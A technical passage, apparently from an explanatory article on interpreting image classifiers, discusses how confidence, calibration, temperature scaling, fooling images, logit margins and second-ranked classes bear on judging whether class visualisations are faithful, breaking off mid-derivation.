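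The baseline, meaning the confidence a classifier gives real photographs, differs widely between classifiers. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top probability above 99.999% for a classifier tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A synthesised image with 99.9% confidence would score below the typical photograph there. For the tigers in the VITAL paper, where real photographs got 86.3%, the same score would be far above the baseline. It would be no better evidence that the image shows a tiger than a score near 86%, and may be slightly worse, since the search may have exaggerated some cue beyond anything in a photograph.

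### Calibration and temperature

One reason for these differences is that confidence isn't automatically a trustworthy probability. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes

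$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their mean confidence.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had worsened even as classification errors fell, and for years the typical fault was overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were instead underconfident on ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). A lower confidence from ConvNeXt may therefore reflect the network's underconfidence more than the content of the image.

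The standard repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/T}}$$

For the earlier sheep example, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the result depends heavily on $T$:

| Temperature | Sheep | Dog | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

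The image is the same in every row, and sheep always comes first. Dividing the logits by a positive number can't change their order, so the predicted class and the classifier's accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

To choose $T$, an engineer takes labelled photographs not used in training and finds the value that makes the correct labels most probable. Hekler and colleagues cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 this way. Mattei and Loureiro point out that the method fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on those photographs, perhaps because there are too few of them. The best $T$ is then zero, which raises every confidence to 100%.

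Changing the temperature never reorders the classes for one image, but it can change how images rank by confidence in the target class. Suppose image A has one rival class, 2 logits below the target, and image B has twenty rivals, each 5 logits below. At $T = 1$, both images have a confidence of 88.1%. At $T = 2$, image A has 73.1% and image B only 37.9%. So a tester who ranks visualisations by confidence, or compares them with photographs, has to use one temperature throughout and state it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports results both with and without temperature scaling, because differences in confidence can hide trends in calibration between models.

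Even a well-calibrated classifier's confidence in a synthesised image is not the probability that the image shows the class. Calibration is a property of averages over photographs, and a synthesised image comes from a search, not a random draw from those photographs. A perfectly calibrated classifier could give 99.99% confidence to static that no camera will ever record, and its calibration error would not change. Temperature scaling, which is meant to correct calibration, can fail even on corrupted photographs. When Hekler and colleagues tested EVA on the two most severe levels of image corruption, temperature scaling increased its calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034.

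### Images evolved to pass

Nguyen and colleagues gave the classic demonstration that the confidence check is too weak. They tested two convolutional networks, a version of AlexNet trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and LeNet trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. AlexNet's normal error rate was 42.6% on photographs, while LeNet's was only 0.94% on digits.

Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the classifier's output probabilities, not its gradients. For each class, the algorithm stores the image that has received the highest confidence so far. At each step it picks a stored image at random, makes random changes to a copy and runs the copy through the classifier. The copy replaces the stored image for any class in which it gets a higher confidence. An image evolved for one class can therefore become the starting point for another.

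The researchers encoded the images in two ways. With the *direct encoding*, the algorithm stored every pixel separately and began with random values. Each value initially had a 10% chance of mutating, and that chance halved every 1,000 generations. The results look like static. With the *indirect encoding*, the algorithm stored a small network that computes a pixel's colour from its position. The network is built from functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so its pictures tend to have repetition and symmetry. One mutation can alter the whole picture.

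The indirect encoding could draw recognisable things. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used it to breed pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for such a picture was often related to the name the visitor gave it. The researchers had hoped their own images would be recognisable too.

On the digits, the direct encoding reached 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations, with images that look nothing like handwriting. The indirect encoding took only a few generations. Its images tended to have features related to the target digit, such as vertical bars for 1 and a horizontal bar in the lower half for 2.

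ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations, the direct encoding had a median confidence of only 21.59%, though it reached 99% for 45 classes. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The supplement gives the confidence of the same network on the 50,000 validation photographs, which makes a comparison possible:

| Images | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| Evolved, indirect encoding | 88.11% |
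| Photographs classified correctly | 86.7% |
| All validation photographs | 60.3% |
| Photographs classified wrongly | 33.7% |
| Evolved, direct encoding | 21.59% |

For the photographs, the confidence is in the class the network ranked first, which is the wrong class in the misclassified group. No confidence threshold separates the indirectly encoded evolved images from the photographs. For example, a threshold of 86.7% would reject half of the correctly classified photographs and still accept more than half of these evolved images.

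Gradient ascent, the usual way to make class visualisations, passed the confidence check even more easily. Following the gradient of the confidence with no penalty produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99% confidence. Adding a penalty on pixel values made the images more recognisable but lowered their average confidence slightly, to 98.6%.

The researchers made their own careful judgement that people wouldn't recognise the evolved images. Once viewers know the label, they can see features of the class in many of the images, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. The images often repeat these features, which raises the classifier's confidence a little. The researchers' explanation is that the classifier only has to separate classes from one another, so it can assign a class a much larger region of image space than real photographs occupy.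 An image deep inside that region gets high confidence however little it resembles a photograph.

### Teaching a classifier to reject the images

An obvious remedy is to train the classifier on images that fool it. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and then evolved new images to fool that network.

Retraining with a new class for fooling images did not work for the digits. Each network learned to reject the old images, but evolution found new ones. The new class began with 6,000 evolved images and gained another 1,000 in each later round, until fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence of newly evolved images fluctuated over 15 rounds, dropping to 72.5% in the fourth but returning to 99.15% by the last.

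The remedy worked much better for ImageNet. Adding 9,000 evolved images as a separate class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The researchers suspect that evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits, which are simple strokes themselves.

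However, the retrained ImageNet network had partly learned to recognise a style. The researchers gave it 70 PicBreeder pictures that it had never seen and that people could recognise, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class because of how they were drawn. A visualisation may therefore get low confidence from a network like this because it resembles the rejected style, rather than because it lacks evidence for the class.

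### Whether newer classifiers still make confident errors

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the evolution experiments on AlexNet and on two later networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On AlexNet, median confidence was 90.8% for the indirect encoding and 25.9% for the direct one, close to the original results. ResNet-50 was harder to fool, with a median of 51.6% for the indirect encoding at the original search length and 81.8% after a longer search. The transformer was the easiest to fool in most tests. Direct encoding, which had mostly failed on AlexNet at the original length, reached a median of 95.1% on the transformer.

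They then tried a much cruder search, which starts with a black image, picks a pixel and one of its colour channels at random, sets that channel to a random value, and keeps the change if the target confidence rises. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence was 96.9% for AlexNet, 98.0% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for the transformer, and the search had changed less than 4% of the pixels. The means were lower for the two convolutional networks, at 75.4% and 79.5%, because the search didn't reach high confidence for a minority of their classes. Still, an almost entirely black image with coloured specks can pass the confidence check for most ImageNet classes.

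Gupta and colleagues also retrained the networks with a fooling class, but the effect was much weaker than in the original ImageNet experiment. AlexNet's median for the indirect encoding fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%. This is probably because they retrained only the final layer, which can only reweight features that the earlier layers already compute, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole network for about ten days. The two results are therefore compatible, and the newer one doesn't show that full retraining would fail on a transformer.

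Classifiers usually don't give an image high confidence just because it is strange. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested ImageNet classifiers on simple artificial images, including plain black, plain white and smooth noise. They set the confidence threshold to accept 95% of real ImageNet photographs. For a vision transformer, at most 0.5% of the images in any of seven artificial categories exceeded the threshold. There were exceptions, such as a ConvNeXt that accepted 60.5% of the images with one pattern. But confident errors are usually found only by searching, which is how class visualisations are made.

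Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured how much a gradient search raises a classifier's confidence on noise. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 94.9% on real test photographs and 82.5% on smoothed noise. After the search altered the noise within set limits, confidence rose to 100.0%. For a classifier with 100 classes, the figures were 75.1% for photographs, 61.4% for noise and 100.0% for optimised noise.

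They also proved that one form of the problem is built into many networks. In a ReLU network, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, the space of possible inputs divides into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. If the pixel values of an image $x$ are multiplied by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, the image eventually stays in one region, where the logit of class $k$ is

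$$S_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^T x + a_k$$

The lead of the class with the largest $v_k^T x$ over the others then grows without limit, and its confidence approaches 100%. A higher temperature only delays this. Real pictures have bounded pixel values, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but clipping a picture to 8 bits doesn't protect against this kind of pattern. When the researchers scaled noise up until it got 99.9% confidence and then clipped it to the legal range, four ordinarily trained classifiers still gave over 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the results.

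Training can help if it includes a search for images that wrongly get high confidence. When Hein and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 classifier to give noise equal probabilities for all ten classes, its confidence on noise fell to 10%, but noise optimised to raise confidence still got 98.5%. The digit retraining failed in a similar way, as each network rejected only the examples it had already seen. When they instead trained on the most confidently classified image that a search could find near each noise sample, optimised noise got only 11.2%, and errors on photographs did not increase. A high score from such a classifier is harder to get, so it is probably better evidence that an image shows the target class. But the test searched only within a limited distance of the noise, and a visualisation program has no such limit.

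*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) also uses an extra class, built so that it provably dominates the original classes far from the training data. That guarantee may not cover visualisations, which can get high confidence without leaving the normal range of pixel values.

### Why a pass is nearly empty

Checking the classifier's confidence in the target class is circular because the search that produced the image has already raised that confidence. If the target class is "bee", a working program will produce an image that passes the check whether it shows a bee, bee-coloured stripes or static.

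Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. The evidence in a pass depends on how much more often faithful images pass than unfaithful ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unfaithful})} \times \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}$$

If 99% of faithful images and 97% of unfaithful ones pass, a tester who was 50% sure that an image was faithful should be 50.5% sure after it passes, or 25% sure after it fails. These pass rates are invented, but they are not far from what the fooling experiments suggest.

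The same measurement is worth more when nothing has optimised the images against the classifier. Smutny and Jones (2025), in *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training*, used video-game software to render pictures of cats and dogs, then compared a pretrained classifier's confidence on these with its confidence on photographs. The rendering software had no access to the classifier, so high confidence was not guaranteed in advance. (Their comparison leaves out every image for which no suitable cat or dog class was among the top three, so it probably flatters the renderings.)

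Optimisation can even make a classifier more confident in altered images than in clean ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested, on 14 classifiers, whether confidence could distinguish clean photographs from ones altered with adversarial patterns. When the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, the clean photograph had the higher confidence in only about 2% of random pairs, against the 50% expected by chance. Checking whether the decision stayed the same under small changes to the image worked better, at 73%, but the attack had not been designed to pass that test. A visualisation made with random shifts and crops has been designed to stay stable under them, so testing it for stability under shifts is also partly circular.

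The same fault has affected a well-known metric. Researchers have often judged image generators by the *Inception Score*, which uses an ImageNet classifier called Inception:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability distribution over classes for one image, and $p(y)$ is the average of these distributions over all generated images. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. With 1,000 classes the maximum is 1,000, which a generator reaches if the classifier is 100% confident about every image and all classes appear equally often.

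Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, used activation maximisation as an image "generator". It starts from random pixels, takes 100 small gradient steps to raise the probability of one class, outputs the result and moves on to the next class. Its Inception Score, where higher is meant to be better, was 986.10. This is about 15 times the score of real ImageNet photographs, which was between 63 and 66 depending on the version of the classifier. When they started from an ordinary image generator's pictures instead, the score was 900.15, although the altered pictures looked no more natural than before.

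Barratt and Sharma add that even researchers who don't optimise the score directly push slowly towards images that exploit the classifier if they use the score to choose between models or to decide when to stop training. The same applies to someone who tries twenty settings of a visualisation program and publishes the picture with the highest confidence.

A failure is more useful than a pass, and its cause is often easy to find. If the optimiser's internal image passes but the saved file fails, the classifier's confidence depended on values that rounding or clipping removed. If the file passes with one crop but fails with another, the pattern depends on its exact position. If real photographs of the class also get unusually low confidence, the preprocessing is probably wrong.

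Sometimes none of these applies, and the confidence is low even though the target logit is high. Other classes must then have high logits too. Nguyen and colleagues had their weakest results on cats and dogs, and they give two possible explanations. One is that the network has seen more cats and dogs, and so is harder to fool about them. The other is that ImageNet has many similar breeds. An image made for Japanese spaniel is likely to suit Blenheim spaniel too, so the two classes share the probability, as with the hartebeest and the impala. An image with low confidence of this kind may still contain dog-like evidence, and the classes that share the probability help to show what that evidence is.

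## The second-ranked class and the margin

A search that maximises the logit for "bee" does not directly optimise the logits of the other 999 classes. The second-ranked class is a side effect of what the image contains, so a tester can learn more from it than from the confidence, which the search raises by design. If two images both get 90% for "bee", but the second-ranked class is "fly" for one and "shower curtain" for the other, the classifier has probably responded to different things in them.

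### Margin and probability gap

A tester can measure the target's lead over the runner-up in logits or in probabilities. The *margin* is the difference in logits, and the *probability gap* is the difference in probabilities:

$$m = S_c - \max_{k \neq c} S_k \qquad\qquad g = P_c - \max_{k \neq c} P_k$$

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) compares both measures, among others, as signals for when a classifier should decline to label a photograph.

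The margin determines the ratio of the top two classes' probabilities, $P_c / P_r = e^m$, where $r$ is the runner-up. The target is about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up at a margin of 1, and about 22,000 times at a margin of 10. The difference between the two probabilities can't exceed 1, so it hardly changes once confidence is near 100%. It also depends on the scores of all the other classes, while the margin depends only on the top two. A margin of 6 gives 99.8% confidence if every other class is far behind the runner-up, but a margin of 7 gives only 52% if 999 classes tie for second.

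Changing the temperature can change how images rank by confidence or by probability gap, but not by margin, because it divides every margin by the same number.

Three invented images show what each number misses. The classifier has 1,000 classes.

| Image | Target logit | Runner-up logit | All other logits | Confidence | Runner-up's probability | Gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 | 0 | 72.8% | 26.8% | 0.460 | 1 |
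| B | 12 | 2 | 0 | 99.4% | 0.005% | 0.994 | 10 |
| C | 7 | −5 | −5 | 99.4% | 0.0006% | 0.994 | 12 |

Images A and B have the same target logit, but in image A a second class has a logit nearly as high. If the target is Indian elephant and the second class is African elephant, a target probability of 73% may be about as high as a good picture of an elephant can get.

Images B and C have equal confidence, and C has the larger margin. But C's target logit is only 7, and its confidence reaches 99.4% because the other classes' logits are so low. C has much weaker positive evidence for the target than B, which a tester can see only by looking at the target logit.

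Even then, the tester needs photographs of the class for comparison, because zero has no fixed meaning on the logit scale. Adding 5 to every logit of image C raises the target from 7 to 12 and every other class from −5 to 0 without changing the probabilities. C's evidence for the target class is weak only if photographs of that class typically get target logits near 12 while the other classes stay near 0.

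Many classifiers probably can't produce anything as extreme as C. The usual training loss is $-\log P_c$, where $c$ is the correct class. Its gradient is $P_c - 1$ for the correct logit and $P_k$ for every other logit, and these add up to zero. With plain gradient descent, the updates to the last layer's weights therefore cancel out across the classes. Training usually also shrinks all the weights a little at each step, so their sum over the classes drifts towards zero, and the average logit ends up nearly the same for every image. A search on such a classifier can lower the few logits that compete with the target while hundreds of irrelevant ones rise slightly, but it can't lower all 999 rivals by 5.

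Repetition can inflate the margin too. *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues, 2020) shows an image for "Madagascar cat" with two cats after 100 steps, three after 200 and four after 500. Suppose two cats give logits of 6 for the target and 4 for the runner-up, and both logits grow in proportion to the number of cats. Four cats then give 12 and 8, so the margin doubles from 2 to 4 although the picture is no more specific.

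Cattelan and Silva found that subtracting the mean logit and dividing by the overall size of the logits made it much easier to detect mistakes on photographs for many of the 84 ImageNet classifiers they tested. A margin scaled in the same way would not grow with simple repetition, but it is not known whether it works better on synthesised images.

### Objectives that push rivals down

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit to avoid results like image C. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) also reports better-looking images from maximising logits. It leaves open whether maximising softmax probabilities gives worse images because the search can suppress the other classes or because softmax is harder to optimise through.

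The gradient shows when rivals matter. For the logarithm of the confidence it is

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial I} = (1 - P_c)\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial I}$$

The search pushes each rival's logit down in proportion to that rival's probability. At the start, when all 1,000 classes are about equally likely, the target's logit has a weight of 0.999 and each rival's has 0.001. In image A, the target has a weight of 0.272 and the runner-up 0.268, so the search puts almost as much weight on lowering the runner-up as on raising the target. This objective therefore tends to eliminate close runners-up, so a large margin is partly a result of the objective itself.

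Maximising the plain probability multiplies this gradient by $P_c$, which makes the first steps about a thousand times smaller. That fits what Nguyen and colleagues suspect in their survey, that bad optimisation spoiled the early attempts. But Olah and colleagues tried an objective equivalent to the log-probability and found it no better than the plain probability. The two reports may not conflict, because Olah and colleagues add that a strong generative prior fixes the problem, and Nguyen and colleagues had such a prior when the log-probability worked well for them.

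Despraz, Gomez and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Deep Neural Networks Representations*, penalise the other classes openly. Their program minimises

$$-a_c + \lambda \sum_{k \neq c} a_k + R$$

where $a_k$ is the logit of class $k$ with negative values replaced by zero, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $R$ keeps the image or its code within reasonable limits. They chose the cut-off at zero so that the search gains nothing by making other classes negative. Leaving out $R$, image A has a loss of $-12 + 11\lambda$, image B $-12 + 2\lambda$ and image C $-7$. The program prefers B to C for any $\lambda$ below 2.5, so this objective guards fairly well against the weak evidence in image C.

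However, it still pushes every positive rival logit towards zero. A low runner-up score for an image made this way is therefore not evidence that the image is specific to its class, because the search was set up to lower that score. A runner-up score that stays high despite the penalty is more informative, since it means the search failed to separate the two classes. For instance, the paper's images for "crib" and "cradle" both showed a baby, and a shared feature like that could keep both logits high.

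Penalising rivals also changes what the image shows. Nguyen and colleagues suggest raising the impala logit while lowering the hartebeest logit, to study how a classifier distinguishes the two antelopes. The result might emphasise the horns and leave out the legs and hooves, which the classifier may need to tell an impala from a sofa. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* reports a preliminary result of this kind. Images for Indian and African elephant were almost indistinguishable when the search maximised logits, but showed distinct patterns when it maximised softmax probabilities. The researchers could not yet fully interpret those patterns.

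### Reading the runner-up's identity

If the search maximised only the target's logit, the runner-up class offers a first guess at what the image contains. If the target and runner-up are both dog breeds, the image probably contains features that dogs share, such as a muzzle or ears. If the runner-up resembles the target only in its surface, the evidence is more likely to be texture. An unrelated runner-up suggests an adversarial pattern or an artefact of the search. Each of these guesses has exceptions.

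Tests that use the second-ranked class assume that it carries information, which isn't obvious, since ImageNet classifiers learn from one label per photograph. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had people check which of several candidate labels applied to each validation photograph. The classifiers' second and third predictions were correct much less often than the first, but far more often than chance. In photographs, then, the second-ranked class is often present.

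Each target class also tends to have a default runner-up that has little to do with the picture. The last layer of most classifiers computes the logit of class $k$ as $S_k = w_k^T h + b_k$, where $h$ holds the features from the previous layer. *Diffexplainer* (2024) points out that a single feature in a late layer is likely to contribute to several classes. If a search moves $h$ along the target's weights $w_c$, every other logit changes in proportion to $w_k^T w_c$, and the class whose weights overlap most with the target's tends to come second.

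Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, measure this overlap by the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights:

$$\mathrm{Vis}(i,j) = \frac{w_i^T w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert w_j \rVert}$$

In GoogLeNet, 95% of class pairs have weights with a cosine similarity below 0.1, but eggnog and mixing bowl have 0.25, because photographs of eggnog nearly always include a bowl. If all classes had weights of equal length and no constant term, a search that raised eggnog to 12 by moving $h$ exactly along its weights would raise mixing bowl to 3 and most other classes to less than 1.2, even if the image looked like static. A real search can't control $h$ so precisely, but a sensible runner-up is still weaker evidence than it first appears.

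### Measuring how related two classes are

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) measure the severity of a mistake by the height of the lowest category that contains both the predicted class and the correct one. For two breeds of terrier, that category is "terrier", and for a terrier and a cat it is higher up. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) uses a related distance, under which calling a cat a dog is a less severe mistake than calling it a car. A tester can apply either measure to the target and the runner-up.

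Raw heights are hard to compare between targets. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) found that in a large subset of ImageNet, most classes have no other class at a height of one. A class at a given height can therefore be one target's nearest possible relative but a fairly distant relative of another.

The Wu–Palmer similarity, which Mopuri and colleagues use, partly corrects for this by taking depth into account:

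$$\mathrm{Wup}(x,y) = \frac{2\,d(a)}{d(x) + d(y)}$$

Here $d$ is the depth below the top of the hierarchy and $a$ is the lowest category that contains both classes. If $a$ is at depth 12, two breeds at depth 14 have a similarity of 0.86. If $a$ is at depth 4, a breed at depth 14 and a vehicle at depth 10 have a similarity of 0.33. Half of all pairs of ImageNet classes score above 0.4 and only 5% score above 0.7, so a value of 0.5 doesn't indicate a close relation.

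A tester also needs to allow for how many classes there are of each kind. Mopuri and colleagues count 117 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes. If the target is a dog, a runner-up picked at random would be another dog about 12% of the time.

WordNet describes meaning rather than appearance. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) found that a football helmet is close to a soccer ball in a network's outputs but far from it in WordNet. Mopuri and colleagues give the best example of two classes with a similar surface. Brain coral and jackfruit, both covered in bumps, have a low WordNet similarity (0.46) but a high weight overlap (0.23). When GoogLeNet classified a real photograph of one, the other ranked second. A low WordNet similarity with a high weight overlap is therefore a useful sign of shared appearance, though it doesn't show whether the classes share texture, shape or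 background.

To find out what two classes share, a tester can use a procedure from *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025). The procedure treats each class's last-layer weights as a template and finds the training photographs of one class that best match the other's template. For example, if the brain coral photographs that best match the jackfruit template are all close-ups of bumps, texture is a good explanation of what the two classes share.

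The most direct comparison doesn't need a class hierarchy. The tester runs the 50 validation photographs of the target class through the source classifier and counts how often each class comes second. A class that comes second for 20 of them is an ordinary runner-up, wherever it sits in WordNet. One that never comes second is unusual, but 50 photographs can't show that this never happens, because a class that comes second for 6% of all such photographs still has about a 5% chance of not doing so in a sample of 50.

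The same 50 photographs provide a baseline for the margin. For VITAL images, comparing the second-ranked class or the margin with those of photographs is nearly uninformative, because VITAL matches the activations of photographs, which also reproduces their second-ranked classes.

### Cases where the first guess is wrong

A related class can rank second because of texture. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* notes that its dog images often show blobs of fur texture instead of a dog with four legs. Since all dog breeds have fur, another breed could easily rank second for such an image, even with no dog-shaped outline in it. Related classes can also differ in texture. Dog breeds differ in their coats as well as their build, and of the two frogs the paper compares, bullfrogs often have darker, rougher skin than tree frogs.

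It can also come from an unrecognisable pattern. In the fooling-image experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, one type of evolved image got high confidence for three kinds of lizard, and another type for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. Separate runs of evolution found different patterns for the same groups. These patterns contained something the classifier associates with all the related classes, but people would not have recognised a lizard or a dog in them.

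The second-ranked class also depends on the starting image. Mopuri and colleagues attacked 10,000 correctly classified photographs and recorded where the original class ended up in the ranking. One attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. It never pushed the original class below third place, and it nearly always swapped the top two. If a search starts from a photograph of a mixing bowl and stops as soon as the classifier answers "eggnog", the runner-up will probably be "mixing bowl". The bowl was there from the start, and the change that put eggnog first may be invisible, so this ranking is not good evidence of an object shared by the two classes.

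Stronger optimisation removes this trace. The researchers measured the share of photographs whose original class fell outside the top $K$, and combined the results over a range of $K$ into a score that rises as the original class falls in the ranking. DeepFool scored 0.02 on all four networks. Projected gradient descent, which takes many steps against the original class, scored between 0.68 and 0.83. So a search may have begun from a suspected photograph even if that photograph's class is not in second place.

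The second-ranked class can be unrelated to the target even when the image is faithful, because objects from different classes often appear together. Beyer and colleagues found that 87% of the photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, and 40% of those labelled "convertible" show a car wheel. If a faithful image shows a computer on a desk and one of them is the target, the other could rank close behind. Some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically duplicates, so even an excellent image of either should have a margin near zero.

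Two classes can share a background instead. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) describes a "spurious shared feature", which is associated with two classes and makes the classifier choose one of them when the photograph shows the other. Mopuri and colleagues give the milder example of yurt and alp, which have a weight overlap of 0.137. Images of the two classes share sky, landscape and a similar outline. If "alp" comes second for a yurt image, the mountains behind the tent may be the reason.

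Some classes rank high for almost any disturbed image. When Mopuri and colleagues added the same adversarial pattern to all 50,000 validation photographs, GoogLeNet's predictions covered only 17% of the classes. A tester can check for this by making images for twenty unrelated targets with the same settings. If "shower curtain" comes second for most of them, its second place in a bee image reflects the method or the classifier's response to noise and gives almost no information about bees.

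### No validated threshold

No published study appears to have tested how well the margin or the second-ranked class separates faithful visualisations from misleading ones. Carnemolla and colleagues counted only how often the classifier ranked the target class first. Fel scored sets of 500 class visualisations by their similarity to real photographs of the class and by whether other classifiers recognised them, and warned that no single score is sufficient.

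*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* compares four pairs of look-alike classes, including hartebeest and impala, and is the closest thing to a study of second-ranked classes. For each class, it shows the four training photographs that activated the class's output most, with synthesised images below them and one activation score per image. The synthesised images for a pair resembled each other about as much as the photographs did, which suggests that the similarity came from the classes rather than from a fault in the method. The comparison does not give the rival class's score for the same image, so readers cannot calculate a margin from it.

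Existing cut-offs were chosen for other purposes. Mopuri and colleagues use 0.7 for WordNet similarity and 0.1 for weight overlap because 95% of class pairs fall below those values, not because images above and below them differ in content. A margin threshold tuned on labelled photographs, as in work on declining to answer, separates correct predictions from mistakes, but a synthesised image with a margin of 10 might pass it whether the image showed a bee or static. For now, a tester can report the target logit, margin and runner-up next to the same values for photographs, along with the objective and starting image, but has no evidence for a pass mark.

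## Generated images that the classifier assigns to another class

A search can greatly raise the target's logit and still end with a negative margin, meaning that the source classifier ranks another class first. Görgün and colleagues describe an image that MACO made for "Maltese dog". ResNet-50 assigned 41.3% to silky terrier and 20.0% to coral reef, so Maltese dog got less than 20%. Such a result may mean that the classifier barely separates two classes. It may also come from a mistake in making or scoring the image, in which case it is not evidence about the classifier.

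### How often it happens

Görgün and colleagues measured *top-1 accuracy*, the share of generated images for which the source classifier ranked the target class first. For each method and classifier, they made 3,000 images, three per ImageNet class, from different random starts. In the appendix, they added the method from *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), which uses random colour changes and an image area that grows during the search.

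| Source classifier | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | Plug-In Inversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.30% | 29.43% | 100% | 100% | 99.90% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60.07% | 66.07% | – | 100% | 99.97% |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.53% | 9.20% | 100% | 100% | 99.93% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.30% | 44.33% | – | 100% | 99.80% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.03% | 24.87% | – | 100% | 89.60% |

Görgün and colleagues think that MACO and similar methods add irrelevant features that lead the classifier to predict classes unrelated to the target. Their two examples only partly support this. ResNet-50 classified MACO's tiger image correctly, with 57.5% confidence, and classified the Maltese dog image as another small, long-haired dog. The unrelated classes, apiary for the tiger and coral reef for the dog, were its second-ranked predictions.

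The difference in objectives probably explains much of the gap. Plug-In Inversion minimises $-\log P_c$ and DeepInversion uses a similar loss, so both push down the other classes' scores, while Fourier and MACO only maximise the target class's logit. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) also reports 100% on ResNet-50 for DeepDream, a pixel search with weak penalties, but describes the images as easily recognised as unnatural. A score of 100% therefore mostly confirms that the search optimised its objective. The paper's ResNet-50 scored much lower on real photographs, at 76.1%.

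VITAL gets its high accuracy by matching the activations of reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, the generated images became visibly worse, but top-1 accuracy stayed at 99.93%.

The table comes from Görgün and colleagues' own runs of competing methods, and the results depend on the settings. They ran the Fourier method with MACO's two transformations, random crops and added noise. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, where they ran the Fourier method with ten transformations. They ran MACO with the same crops and noise as Görgün and colleagues, but with a different optimiser, on 512-pixel images and on other classifiers.

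The three scores in their benchmark do not include the source classifier's own accuracy. However, six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made from a ResNetV2. It would be strange for them to do that well on images that the source itself usually misclassifies, so the 29.43% figure probably reflects one set-up rather than MACO in general. The DeepInversion result looks more reliable, since Yin and colleagues also report 100% on ResNet-50, with batches of 1,216 images instead of 64.

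### How a search for one class ends in another

With a logit objective, a rival can simply rise faster than the target. One small step of size $\eta$ along the target's gradient changes the two logits by about

$$\Delta S_c \approx \eta\,\lVert \nabla S_c \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \Delta S_k \approx \eta\, \nabla S_k^T \nabla S_c$$

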